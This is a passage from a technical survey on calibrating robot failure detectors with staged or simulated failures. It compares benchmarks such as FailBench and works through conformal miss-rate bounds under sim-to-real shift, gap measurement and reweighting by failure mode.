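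Recording length matters for calibration because the highest score in a run can only rise as the run goes on. A simulated failure that flails until a time limit has many more chances to produce a high score than a real one that someone stops after two seconds. A threshold set on the long failures could therefore be too high for the short ones. Which kind is more realistic depends on how the robot will be used. If no operator will be there to stop it, real failures will also continue longer, and the interrupted recordings will be unrepresentative. The two settings also used different tasks and policies, so recording length may not fully explain the difference between their results.

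### What FailBench can say about origin

One robot and four tasks are a narrow base, so the same comparison across many laboratories would help. Navasardyan and colleagues built FailBench partly to measure whether arranged failures behave differently from natural ones. It contains 2,197 attempts, 1,176 of them failures, from 12 real and 2 simulated sources, which the researchers sort by how the failures arose. "Organic" failures happened unplanned while a policy or a human operator controlled the robot. "Planned" failures are deliberate mistakes or scripted episodes, and "synthetic" failures were created after the recording. Thirteen VLMs judged from each completed recording whether the attempt had succeeded.

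Their scores for individual sources can be averaged by origin:

| Origin | Sources | Failures | Mean balanced accuracy | Scores of individual sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organic | 8 | 848 | 0.61 | 0.52 to 0.66 |
| Planned | 3 | 168 | 0.67 | 0.61 and 0.72 |
| Synthetic | 2 | 100 | 0.64 | 0.61 and 0.66 |

The average for planned sources leaves out REFLECT, which has no successes, and the table omits a source with 60 failures of undocumented origin. Many of the 13 judges score near chance on all sources, which shrinks the differences between source types. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, averages about 0.74 on organic sources, 0.79 on planned and 0.83 on synthetic.

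These figures point the same way as FoMo-FD's, but they are weaker evidence than they look. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures recognised and the share of successes recognised, so

balanced accuracy = 1 − (miss rate + false alarm rate)/2.

A detector can reach a balanced accuracy of 0.75 by missing no failures and rejecting half of all successes, or by missing half of all failures and rejecting no successes. RoboFAC-7B, one of the specialised detectors, labelled all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes as failures on the real recordings from its own dataset. It therefore missed no failures, but its balanced accuracy was 0.53. One source of recordings can score higher than another because its successes are easier to recognise, even if detectors miss failures equally often in both.

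Unlike a runtime detector, the judges also see a finished attempt before giving a verdict, and they have no threshold to calibrate. A judge may be able to decide from an apple lying on the table at the end of a video, but a detector that relied on the same evidence would flag the failure too late. Only REFLECT, which has 30 scripted failures, gives a plain miss rate. Gemini 3 Flash missed 60% of them, and Gemma-4-31B, the second-best judge, missed 27%. REFLECT has no natural failures for comparison.

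The larger problem is that each source has failures of only one origin, along with its own robots, cameras, tasks and labelling rules, so the effect of origin can't be separated from those other differences. The lowest organic score, 0.52, comes from REASSEMBLE, a dataset of precise assembly tasks in which success can depend on whether two parts have made contact. Deliberate failures in the same tasks might be just as hard to see. In PhAIL, another organic source, 61 of the 67 failures are timeouts. The organic scores vary by 14 points, more than twice the difference between the organic and planned averages.

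The comparison also depends on which sources count as synthetic. RoboReward, one of the two in that group, contains no staged failures. It consists of real clips, and FailBench counts those with low quality scores as failures. Without RoboReward, the only synthetic source is BridgeDataV2-Fail, whose score of 0.61 matches the organic average.

### Detectors trained on staged failures

FailBench is more informative about detectors trained on failure data. The five specialised detectors all scored below their base models, by 9 points for ViFailback-8B, 6 for RoboReward-8B, 4 for RoboFAC-7B, and less than half a point each for FailSense and Guardian, the VLM trained partly on recordings with altered instructions.

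Guardian's near tie conceals large differences. Two of the FailBench sources come from its own makers. Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian*, describe how they recorded UR5-Fail by running a policy on 16 tasks with a real arm and labelling each step by hand, so its execution failures are natural. They constructed BridgeDataV2-Fail from successful recordings and trained Guardian on other examples from the same procedure. They used UR5-Fail only for testing. Separating these two sources from the rest gives the following scores:

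| Test data | Guardian | Its base model |
|---|---|---|
| BridgeDataV2-Fail: staged, same procedure as in training | 0.850 | 0.560 |
| UR5-Fail: natural, same makers | 0.742 | 0.578 |
| The other eleven sources | 0.596 | 0.639 |
| All thirteen | 0.627 | 0.629 |

Guardian leads by 29 points on failures constructed like its training data and by 16 on natural failures from its makers' own robots, but trails by 4 everywhere else. The 16-point lead shows that it learned to detect more than the traces of one construction method. Still, testing it only on held-out staged failures would have greatly overestimated its performance on other people's robots.

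FailBench also compares real and simulated sources. Staging confounds this comparison less, because both simulated sources contain natural failures of robot policies. The 13 detectors ranked almost identically on simulated and real sources, with a rank correlation of 0.95, where 1 would mean the same order. Simulation was a rougher guide to each detector's score. The simulated sources were about 1.3 points easier on average, but some detectors showed larger differences, in both directions. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.75 on simulated and 0.68 on real sources, while ViFailback-8B scored 0.54 on simulated and 0.60 on real sources.

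### Real and planted faults outside robotics

Researchers in other fields have run comparisons that robotics lacks. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) changes only the origin of the fault. The task is always to review Verilog code, which describes digital circuits, and decide whether it meets a specification. Each of the 42 circuit designs has a correct version, a version with a real mistake that a language model made when writing the code, and a version with a planted mistake, such as a swapped operator. Twelve language models reviewed each version separately.

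The reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%). The direction was the same for ten of the twelve models. Rejections of the correct code barely changed, at 22% and 21%, so the reviewers had not simply become more suspicious. Mahmud suggests that a planted bug changes one visible symbol, whereas a real one sits in code that a model wrote to look right. This is the cleanest evidence that planted faults can be easier to catch even when everything around them is the same. It comes from code review, so it supports the idea, but its figures can't be applied to robots.

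The same study shows how wrong labels can create a false gap of this kind. Before an audit, most reviewers seemed to miss 30 to 50% of the bugs from one code generator. All of these apparent misses came from three modules whose logic was correct but which had failed their tests because of how the simulator handled delays. Natural failures are more prone to mislabeling than planted ones, because nobody knows in advance what went wrong. Researchers who find more misses among natural robot failures should therefore check the missed runs by hand.

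Whether synthetic faults resemble real ones can also depend on the application. In *Effectiveness of Synthetic Defects for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Small Load Carriers*, Wahyudi, Paxton and colleagues (2026) studied reusable containers that factories inspect for damage. They blended textures into images of undamaged containers to create artificial defects, then trained a classifier on them. On real defects, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.65 when the artificial defects were made with a standard recipe and 0.70 when they matched the size and position of real damage. Adding 10% of the real defects to the training data raised the AUROC to 0.88. On a common benchmark of surface textures, by contrast, synthetic defects alone gave 0.995 and 10% of the real ones gave 0.994.

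To look for an explanation, the researchers computed the average change that real defects cause in the classifier's features, did the same for synthetic defects, and measured the angle between the two average changes. An angle of 0° means both kinds of defect change the features in the same direction, and 90° means the changes are unrelated. The angle was 42° for the benchmark's textures, 65° for its objects and 73° for the containers. Two halves of the real container defects differed by only 23°, so random variation accounts for a small part of the 73°.

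Across these three groups, AUROC fell as the angle grew, although three points can't establish a rule. The experiment also concerns training, where synthetic defects can help without being realistic. Three methods that used them only to help learn what undamaged containers look like reached 0.87 to 0.90. For calibration, the risk is that a staging method can work almost perfectly on a benchmark but poorly on someone's own equipment. Measuring the angle for a robot's failure features would be a simple check, but it requires some real failures.

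### Preserving a ranking and preserving a rate

In *DataTrace*, Kwok, Lin and Luo (2027) tested AI agents that search for the causes of faults in data pipelines, the chains of programs that turn raw records into reports. The researchers injected most faults themselves, for instance by duplicating records or renaming a column. They also built tasks, which they call organic, from problems that database users had reported. In a first comparison, the two sets had no fault types in common, so the total variation distance between them (half the sum of the absolute differences in each type's share) was 1.0, the maximum.

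Even so, the three agents kept their order. The same happened in a larger comparison with newer models:

| Model | Injected faults located | Organic faults located |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.8% | 97.4% (38 of 39) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 41.4% | 5.0% (2 of 40) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19.5% | 0.0% (0 of 40) |

The three models ranked in the same order on injected and organic faults, but this would happen by chance one time in six, so it is modest evidence that rankings carry over, and Kwok and colleagues make no general claim. The rates did not carry over. GPT-5.6 Sol did much better on organic faults than on injected ones, and the other two did much worse, so no single correction factor could convert the injected-fault rates into the organic ones. The agents' situation also differed, because in the organic tasks only the user's report stated what the pipeline should have produced, while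 with injected faults the report was an optional clue.

Staged failures can be enough to choose between detectors but not to calibrate one, because calibration requires a correct miss rate as well as a correct ranking. For example, two detectors might miss 2% and 5% of staged failures, but 12% and 30% of real ones. The staged results rank them correctly, but an operator who tolerates a miss rate of up to 5% would approve both, and both would exceed that limit on real failures. The ranking holds whenever the real miss rate rises with the staged one. Estimating the real rate requires knowing the exact relationship between the two, which can only be measured with real failures. AUROC has the same limitation for a single detector, since it depends only on how the scores order failures and successes, not on where the threshold is set.

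Detectors can also rank differently on induced and natural failures, particularly when they rely on different signals. In the surgical study, FoMo-FD, its version without commands and logpZO hold the top three places for both kinds of failure, but the order below them changes. RND caught 45% of induced failures and ensemble uncertainty caught 24%, with the same false alarm rate. Of the 90 natural failures, however, RND missed 59 and ensemble uncertainty missed 42. Someone choosing between these two on induced failures would therefore have picked the one that missed more natural failures.

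## What does a miss-rate bound computed on staged failures say about real ones?

If a detector's threshold is the k-th lowest score among staged failures, the rank argument bounds its miss rate on further staged failures by β. Whether the bound applies to real failures depends on the score gap, which is the largest difference between the cumulative distributions of scores on staged and real failures (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance). If the gap is small, the bound holds almost unchanged for real failures, but if nobody can limit the gap, an operator can't conclude anything about real failures from the bound.

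### How the bound transfers

Let F_s(t) be the share of staged failures that score below t, and F_r(t) the share of real failures that do. A detector with threshold t misses exactly the failures that score below t, so these two shares are its miss rates. The score gap D is the largest value of |F_r(t) − F_s(t)| over all t. At any threshold, therefore,

F_r(t) ≤ F_s(t) + D.

Calibration picks the threshold from a random sample of staged failures. On average over such samples, F_s at the chosen threshold is at most β, which gives

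P(miss a real failure) ≤ β + D.

With β = 5% and a gap of 0.10, the real miss rate could be as high as 15%. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (Paul and Kuchibhotla, 2026) proves this form of the bound for independent, continuous scores when all the calibration scores share one distribution.

A better-known version uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of scores. "All scores below t" is one such set, so the score gap can never exceed the total variation distance. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, use total variation to bound the rise in the miss rate in a more general setting, where scores may depend on one another and each may have its own distribution. They compare the full list of scores with the same list after the new score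 is swapped with one calibration score. This swap changes two entries, so for n independent staged failures and one real one, the bound is β plus 2n/(n + 1) times the total variation distance. The added term is nearly twice the distance when n is large.

The two distances can differ greatly. Suppose real and staged failure scores are both spread evenly between 0 and 1, but the simulator's software rounds the staged ones to two decimals. The total variation distance is 1, its maximum, because the rounded scores take only 101 values and an unrounded score almost never equals one of them. The score gap is only 0.005, so the bound carries over to real failures almost unchanged. Paul and Kuchibhotla use an example of this kind to show that a guarantee based on total variation can be uninformative while one based on cumulative distributions is nearly exact.

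Without more information, β + D is the tightest possible bound on the real miss rate. If a share D of any staged distribution's probability moves from above the threshold to below it, the result is a possible distribution of real scores. Its gap from the staged distribution is D, and its miss rate is exactly D higher.

An operator who knows D can compensate by calibrating to a stricter target. To keep the real miss rate at 5% with a gap of 0.03, the staged miss rate has to be at most 2%, which requires at least 49 staged failures instead of 19. The extra 30 take little effort to stage. But once the gap exceeds 0.05, even a staged miss rate of zero can't guarantee 5% on real failures. Barber and colleagues note that an additive loss of this kind matters most when the target is very low. At a 1% target, for example, a gap of 0.02 could raise the miss rate to 3%.

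The gap between staged and real failures is dangerous only when real failures score lower than staged ones, because the detector then misses more of them. If real failures score higher, the only harm is false alarms. Comparing miss rates at a single threshold gives a minimum for the gap. FoMo-FD's wrist-camera miss rates on staged and natural failures differed by 11 percentage points, so the gap in those recordings was at least that large and may have been larger at other thresholds.

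### Staged failures don't have to look real

The derivation compares only scores, not images, forces or motions, and Barber and colleagues consider this an important point about their own bound. Applying the same function to two sets of recordings can never increase the total variation distance between them, and often reduces it a great deal, because the function discards information. In one of their examples, the inputs to a linear regression are correlated over time. Swapping two data points noticeably changes the joint distribution of the raw data, however large the sample, but its effect on the regression's errors vanishes as the sample grows.

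A simulated failure with crude lighting and a plain grey background can therefore be good for calibration if the detector scores it as it would score a real one, and adding realism that doesn't affect the score won't improve the calibration.

Realistic appearance is not enough either. In the earlier misalignment example, the real miss rate was about 24 points above the staged one because slight misalignments were common among real failures and rare among staged ones. Better graphics or physics could not bring the score gap below those 24 points, even if every staged misalignment were a perfect copy of a real one of the same size and so received the same score.

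### A perfect result on staged failures and an almost total failure on real ones

A detector might compare the command sent to a gripper with the measured position of its fingers, and score a run 0.9 if the gripper opens without a command and 0.2 if anything else goes wrong. An engineer stages 999 failures by forcing the gripper open while it carries an object. All 999 score 0.9, so the threshold is 0.9 for any β of at least 0.1%, and the detector catches every staged failure.

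Now suppose that 1% of real failures come from a gripper that opens by itself, and 99% from a policy that misjudges where the object is. The policy's mistakes score 0.2, and the detector misses them all. Its real miss rate is 99%, its staged miss rate is 0%, and the score gap is 0.99. The transfer bound holds with equality, but it is useless because it only guarantees a real miss rate of at most 99%.

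In another factory with the same robot, worn grippers might cause every real failure. The score gap there would be zero, and the detector would miss nothing. An engineer who has only the staged failures can't tell which factory the robot is in, because the 999 scores are the same in both. More staged failures or a more elaborate statistical method would not help, since the data would still be the same in both factories. Barber and colleagues reach the same conclusion for conformal prediction in general, that no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions if new data bear "no resemblance to the training data".

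### A measured case from spacecraft images

Unusually complete measurements from a related problem in spacecraft navigation show how bad the mismatch can be in practice. A spacecraft that approaches another one to repair it has to estimate the other's pose (its position and orientation) from camera images. Almost no labelled images from orbit exist, so engineers train and calibrate on computer renderings. The benchmark SPEED+ has about 60,000 rendered images of a satellite called Tango and about 9,500 photographs of a physical mock-up, 6,740 in diffuse light ("lightbox") and 2,791 in harsh direct light ("sunlamp").

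In *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*, Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026) calibrated on renderings and tested on all the photographs. Their network locates 11 landmarks on the satellite and attaches a confidence to each. An image's score is the largest product of confidence and pixel error among the 11, so large errors made with high confidence give the highest scores. The calibrated threshold sets the size of a disc around each predicted landmark, and the prediction set contains every pose that puts all 11 landmarks inside their discs. Coverage is the share of images whose true pose is in the set.

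These are prediction sets and not failure alarms, and errors occur when a score is too high instead of too low. The mathematics is otherwise the same, with uncovered images in the place of missed failures. The researchers measured coverage after calibrating on the original renderings and again after using a program called CycleGAN to make the renderings look like photographs:

| Target coverage | Lightbox, original renderings | Sunlamp, original renderings | Lightbox, translated renderings | Sunlamp, translated renderings |
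|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 96.6% | 96.8% | 94.5% | 93.7% |
| 90% | 80.4% | 66.0% | 93.6% | 92.9% |
| 80% | 31.2% | 10.6% | 92.8% | 91.3% |
| 70% | 10.4% | 1.5% | 92.1% | 87.9% |

With the original renderings, a set meant to contain the true pose 70% of the time contained it in 1.5% of sunlamp images. The score gap must therefore be at least 68 points for sunlamp and, by the same reasoning, at least about 60 for lightbox.

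At a 95% target, though, the original renderings gave slightly more coverage than required, so someone who tested only that target would have missed the 24-point shortfall on sunlamp at 90%. A likely explanation is that the network does very badly on a few renderings. At 95%, the threshold falls among their scores, which are high enough to cover most photographs too. Failure-side calibration could go wrong in the same way. If a few staged failures are so mild that they score almost like successes, a strict target puts the threshold among their scores, low enough to catch most real failures too. A looser target would raise the threshold above those scores and might suddenly miss many real failures. A check at one value of β is therefore weak evidence that the bound holds at another.

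The errors were also hard to notice. Sometimes the discs are incompatible and the set is empty, so the user can tell that something is wrong. But at the 80% target, about 41% of the photographs in either kind of light received a set that looked normal and did not contain the true pose.

Dolgov (2026), in *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification*, found even larger errors on the same photographs with a simpler network that estimates the pose directly. Calibration on 1,000 renderings gave a cone of orientations that should contain the true one 90% of the time, and on new renderings it did, to within about two percentage points. For the versions of the network most accurate on renderings, the cone contained the true orientation in 9 to 15% of sunlamp images and 21 to 38% of lightbox images. To reach 90% on sunlamp images, the cone of the version trained without image augmentation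 would have to widen from about 0.5 to 2.8 radians, and would then include 78% of all possible orientations.

### Calibrating on translated images

CycleGAN learns to convert images from one style to another without matched pairs. Chenni and colleagues trained one for each kind of light, using renderings and unlabelled photographs. Conversion changes textures, noise and glare but leaves the satellite where it was, so the label of the original rendering remains correct. They changed only the images used for calibration and did not retrain the pose network.

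This restored coverage at every tabulated target up to 90%, but at 95% coverage fell about a percentage point short. The share of photographs with a normal-looking but wrong set dropped to between 1.3 and 3.3%. Another converter, DUNIT, gave almost the same coverage, so the improvement doesn't depend on one program.

However, translation did not make the scores match. At the 70% target, coverage was 92% on lightbox and 88% on sunlamp, which still implies gaps of at least 22 and 18 points. The gaps had mainly changed direction. Translated images had become harder for the network than most photographs, so the threshold gave coverage above the target instead of below it. The discs were larger as a result. In two example photographs at the 90% target, the median disc radius was about 11 pixels with the original renderings and 86 to 111 with the translated ones.

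Chenni and colleagues claim no formal guarantee. Their bound depends on the total variation distance between scores on translated images and scores on real ones, which they note cannot be measured without labelled real images. Their test conditions were also favourable, because the converters were trained on the same photographs later used for testing.

Robot engineers could translate simulated failures in this way, since unlabelled footage from a working robot is easy to get. But according to Dolgov, the distances and poses in SPEED+ are distributed alike in renderings and photographs, so only their appearance differs. Staged robot failures can also differ from real ones in their mix of causes, their severity and how the policy responds, and translating the images would not correct these differences.

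### What it costs to measure the gap

To use the transfer bound, someone has to know how large D is, and that takes real failures. The total variation distance is a poor quantity to aim for. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls estimating it impractical without the densities of both distributions. The score gap is easier, because the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits the error of a cumulative distribution estimated from a sample, whatever its shape. If F̂ is the distribution observed in m independent real failures, then

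P(largest |F̂(t) − F_r(t)| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2mε²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives a margin of ε ≈ 1.36/√m at 95% confidence. For a policy that fails in 2% of its runs, like the one that picked up Coke cans, the cost is as follows:

| Real failures | Margin on the gap | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.30 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 0.19 | 2,500 |
| 185 | 0.10 | 9,250 |
| 738 | 0.05 | 36,900 |

The table assumes there are enough staged failures to know their score distribution exactly. Even then, 20 real failures are almost useless for checking whether real scores follow that distribution. If their scores matched the staged ones as closely as a sample of 20 can, the true gap between the distributions could still be about 0.30, so a 5% bound on the miss rate for staged failures would become a 35% bound for real ones. Checking only whether real failures are missed more often than staged ones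 reduces the number of real failures needed for a margin of 0.05 from 738 to 600.

These numbers are high partly because they cover every threshold at once, while an operator usually cares about only one. At a fixed threshold t, the only unknown in the comparison is the real miss rate F_r(t), the share of real failures that score below t. Checking the gap at t therefore means running the detector on real failures and counting the misses, which doesn't use the staged failures.

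The direct count also needs fewer real failures. If the detector catches all of 59 real failures, its miss rate is at most 5% with 95% confidence, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just below 0.05. If it catches all of 20, the limit is 14%, compared with the 35% obtained from the gap.

But anyone who has 59 real failures could calibrate on them directly. If the staged threshold passes the check, none of the 59 scores below it, so the lowest real score is at least as high. Using that score as the threshold gives the same 5% limit with the same confidence, and it can't cause more false alarms, because raising a threshold never does. If the staged threshold fails the check, the lowest real score is still a valid threshold. So for one detector at one threshold, calibrating on staged failures and validating on real ones doesn't reduce the number of real failures needed. The staged ones may still have been useful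 for training.

### Could one measurement serve many detectors?

A laboratory might need to validate its staged failures only once. It could measure the gap between them and real failures, using several hundred real ones, and then calibrate each new detector or policy on staged failures alone.

When the policy hasn't changed and only the detectors are new, the laboratory can save effort more simply by keeping its recordings of real failures and having each new detector score them. This requires no assumption about how staged failures differ from real ones. Testing several detectors on the same failures makes it more likely that one passes by luck, but the correction is mild. To certify ten detectors at a 5% miss rate with 95% confidence in all ten results together, each has to catch all of 104 failures, instead of the 59 needed for a single detector. The recordings must contain everything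 the detectors need, including the policy's internal activations if a detector reads them, and nobody may have used these failures to train or tune the detectors.

A new policy is a harder case because it makes different mistakes, which the old recordings don't represent. The laboratory would then need the gap between staged and real failures to stay the same from one policy to the next.

The available evidence suggests that it often won't. Dolgov tested four versions of the pose network on the same photographs. In two, only the final layers learned from the renderings ("frozen"), and in two the last stage of the image-processing network learned as well ("adapted"). One of each pair also trained on artificially varied brightness, glare and noise ("augmented"). The ranges come from three training runs per version:

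| Network | Mean rotation error on renderings | Coverage on renderings | Coverage on lightbox | Coverage on sunlamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 1.04 rad | 89–90% | 64–71% | 53–59% |
| Frozen, augmented | 1.19 rad | 89–91% | 75–76% | 70–71% |
| Adapted | 0.32 rad | 89–90% | 21–27% | 9–13% |
| Adapted, augmented | 0.32 rad | 91% | 33–38% | 13–15% |

All four met the 90% target on renderings. On sunlamp, the shortfall ranged from about 20 points to almost 80, even though the renderings, photographs and calibration method were the same. A laboratory that measured the gap on the frozen, augmented network and reused it for an adapted one would have badly misjudged the adapted network's shortfall.

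The adapted networks had the larger shortfall in coverage, even though they were more accurate. Adapting them reduced their errors on photographs, but by much less than on renderings. The calibrated cone shrank with the errors on renderings and became too narrow for photographs. The frozen networks kept more of their coverage only because their cones took in roughly half of all orientations. Something similar could happen with robots, because engineers improve policies and detectors in simulation, and each improvement might increase the shortfall.

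The surgical study's results also varied by detector. On the same recordings, FoMo-FD missed natural failures more often than induced ones, while ensemble uncertainty missed induced failures more often.

### Measuring the physical gap instead

One can also measure how far the simulator departs from the physical robot, then derive the consequences for each controller or detector. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) did this for small wheeled robots and a four-legged one in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*. They sent the robot to a random place, gave it a random command, and compared its position a moment later with a simple model's prediction. They estimated the gap as the largest of N such errors. By an argument like the one for the lowest failure score, the chance that a new error exceeds this estimate is at most ε, with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N. At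 95% confidence, 600 observations of the wheeled robots gave a limit that holds in 99.5% of cases, and 100 observations of the four-legged robot gave one that holds in 97%.

They then added random disturbances up to this limit to the model and tested at least ten sets of controllers on it in simulation. The controllers they selected steered the wheeled robots past obstacles in all 40 hardware trials, and the four-legged robot in all 10. This is the best support for the reply, since one set of hardware measurements served many candidate controllers. The trials are weaker evidence, because with no failures in 40 the failure rate could still be 7%, and with none in 10 it could be 26%.

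The method also has limits that matter for failure detection. The 99.5% applies to a single time step. The simulated scenarios last up to 200 steps, and a run of that length would on average include one step that exceeds the limit. The figure also applies only to places and commands drawn as they were in the measurements. In operation, the controller determines both, and a failing controller may take the robot to states that the measurements rarely covered.

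The main problem is that the measured error is in position and heading, not in the failure score. If someone could prove that a real failure never scores more than c below its simulated counterpart, lowering the threshold by c would keep the miss rate within β. But deriving c from the measured error requires a limit on how much the score can change when the robot's state changes slightly. Such a limit is hard to obtain for a neural network that reads camera images, and the images depend on much more than the robot's state. The argument would also cover only failures that have a counterpart in the simulator, and it would not correct the proportions of different failures.

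Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, let the gap vary with the robot's state and command instead of using one worst-case number. They also tested a controller built with an earlier method, which treated the simulator as deterministic and so left random noise out of the measured gap. In 1,000 runs from the same starting point in a simulator with random noise, the controller hit an obstacle 44 times. Their own method allows for the noise, but it measures the gap between a mathematical model and a detailed simulator, and assumes that the simulator is close to reality. They did not measure the gap between the simulator and hardware, which is the one that matters for real failures.

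Other methods require the user to specify the size of the gap between simulation and reality. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) bounds a policy's probability of failure from simulated runs and offers versions of the bound that tolerate a specified gap. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (2024) likewise has the user supply the distance between simulated and real trajectories. These methods give a valid bound for an assumed gap, but the user still has to estimate the gap from real data or guess it.

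## Can staged failures be reweighted or adjusted to represent real ones?

An operator with few recordings of real failures may still know how common each kind is, for example from a service log in which most failures are slight misalignments and only a few are dropped parts. The operator can then reweight the staged failures to match those proportions. Reweighting can't add kinds of failure that nobody staged, or make a staged failure score like a real one.

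### Weighting by failure mode

A failure mode is a kind of failure, such as a dropped object or a misaligned part. At a given threshold, let m₁, m₂ and so on be the detector's miss rates on staged failures of each mode, and let π₁, π₂ and so on be the shares of real failures that belong to each mode. If staged and real failures of the same mode have the same distribution of scores, then

real miss rate = π₁m₁ + π₂m₂ + …

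In the earlier misalignment example, the miss rate is 30% for slight misalignments and 2% for large ones. Weighting these rates by their real shares, 92% and 8%, gives the correct overall miss rate of 28% instead of 3.5%. To calibrate, an engineer picks the highest threshold that keeps the weighted miss rate at or below β.

The shares have to come from real failures, but the detector doesn't have to score those failures, so a written log is enough, and it can be short. If staging has established the two miss rates precisely, twenty logged failures give the real miss rate to within about 3 percentage points. Running the detector on twenty real failures and counting the misses gives it only to within about 20 points.

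This saving depends on the assumption that staged and real failures of the same mode receive similar scores. Modes therefore have to separate failures by severity as well as cause. If the log grouped all misalignments into one mode, the miss rate for that mode would again depend on which sizes the experimenter had induced. The log also has to come from the current policy, because a new policy may produce the failure modes in different proportions.

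Without a log, the miss rate w of the worst mode is still an upper limit, because a weighted average can't exceed its largest term. But that covers only the staged modes. If a share u of real failures belongs to none of them, the detector might miss all of those, so

real miss rate ≤ (1 − u)w + u.

Once u exceeds 5%, this bound can't guarantee a 5% miss rate, however well the detector does on staged failures. With w = 2%, u can be at most about 3%. Showing that with 95% confidence takes 99 real failures that all belong to staged modes, because 0.97⁹⁹ is just below 0.05. That is more than the 59 needed to certify a 5% miss rate directly, although here again a log is enough. Many staged failures are needed too, because showing with 95% overall confidence that none of 15 modes has a miss rate above 2% requires the detector to catch 283 failures of each mode without a miss.

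### What mode weighting predicts for the surgical robot

Huang and colleagues induced 15 failure modes and recorded natural failures in five others, so we can test these formulas on their counts. With the wrist camera, FoMo-FD missed 1 of 10 failures in each of two induced modes (disturbed tissue and frozen cameras), 1 of 20 in a third (dropped rings), and none in the other 12. The worst-mode miss rate is therefore 10%, and no weighting of the induced modes can predict a higher rate. But the detector missed 11 of 90 natural failures, or 12.2%.

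The counts are too small for a 2-point difference to mean much. One miss in 10 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true miss rate of up to 39%, or up to 57% if the limits must hold for all 15 modes together. The natural miss rate could be from about 7% to 21%. An operator who wanted a valid bound on the miss rate of the worst mode from these data would have to use 57%.

Weighting by broad category is a clearer test, because two of the categories contain both natural and induced failures. Two thirds of the natural failures were grasp failures and one third were spatial errors. The detector missed 1 of 30 induced grasp failures and none of 20 induced spatial errors, so the prediction is

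⅔ × 3.3% + ⅓ × 0% = 2.2%.

The actual rate was more than five times as high, even though the weights were exactly right. Most of the error comes from the spatial category, where the detector missed 9 of 30 natural failures. If natural and induced spatial errors were equally easy to catch, all nine misses would fall among the natural ones only about 6 times in 1,000. Needles in unfamiliar starting positions belong to the same category as misaligned rings and shunts, but the two groups have different score distributions.

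Finer modes would avoid this mistake but leave natural failures without a matching induced mode. If misalignment counts as a mode that nobody staged, u is one third. The worst induced grasp mode, dropped rings, has a measured miss rate of 5%, so the bound becomes ⅔ × 5% + ⅓, or about 37%. The natural miss rate is below 37%, but the bound is too loose to be of much use. With the study's own 20 modes, no natural failure belongs to an induced mode, so u is 1 and the bound is 100%. The obvious remedy is to stage misalignments as well, but someone has to see natural failures first to know that misalignments are missing.

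### Weighting individual failures

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani et al., 2019) introduced weighted conformal prediction, which gives each calibration example its own weight. For staged failures, the weight w(x) is a density ratio, calculated by dividing how common failures with features x are in use by how common they are among the staged ones. The method assumes covariate shift, which here means that real and staged failures may have different features, but failures with the same features have the same distribution of scores whether they are real or staged.

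Let W be the total weight of the staged failures and W(t) the weight of those that score below t. For a new failure x, the threshold is the highest staged score t that satisfies

(W(t) + w(x)) / (W + w(x)) ≤ β.

The numerator includes the new failure's own weight because that failure might score lowest of all. If every weight is 1, the method reduces to the usual rule of picking the k-th lowest score. With the correct weights, the miss rate on real failures, averaged over calibration sets, is at most β. When x records only which group an example belongs to, as in an illustration in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the weights are ratios of group frequencies, and the method amounts to mode weighting with a finite-sample correction.

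A runtime detector can't determine w(x) while a run is still in progress. It can instead use the largest possible weight, B, for every run, which can only lower the threshold.

Large weights increase the number of staged failures needed. In the misalignment example, slight misalignments make up 92% of real failures and 5% of staged ones, so each has a weight of about 17, while a large misalignment has a weight below 0.1. For a 5% target, the rule needs a total weight of at least 19B, which takes about 330 staged failures instead of 19. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) points out that weighting reduces the effective sample size, usually estimated as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. By that estimate, 950 staged failures, 50 of them slight misalignments, have an effective sample size of about 59.

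Planning for the largest weight can be too pessimistic. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which the weight is about 21 in one region and 0.99 everywhere else. Any bound scaled by the largest weight is as loose as if the calibration set were about 21 times smaller, although almost all of the set needs no correction.

Finding the weights is harder. *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (2024) calls a known density ratio the key assumption of the method. In practice, analysts often estimate the ratio by training a classifier to distinguish examples from the two distributions and converting its probabilities into odds. This works well when unlabelled examples from the new setting are plentiful, as in a hospital that can collect thousands of scans before anyone diagnoses them. For failure-side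 calibration, however, the examples from the new setting are real failures, which the operator lacks. Ordinary footage of the robot is plentiful, but someone has to find the failures in it.

A classifier trained on images could also learn to recognise the simulator's graphics. It would then give nearly every simulated failure a weight close to zero, including those that receive the same scores as real ones. Estimating the ratio from a few features that plausibly determine the score, such as the cause, size and speed of a fault, is safer. But if those features leave out something that affects the score, the covariate-shift assumption fails.

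No one can estimate the ratio for a kind of failure that was never staged. In the earlier gripper example, no staged failure came from a misjudged position, so the staged density of such failures is zero and their ratio is infinite. There are also no staged failures of this kind to reweight. All the staged failures score 0.9, so any set of weights gives either a threshold of 0.9 or no threshold.

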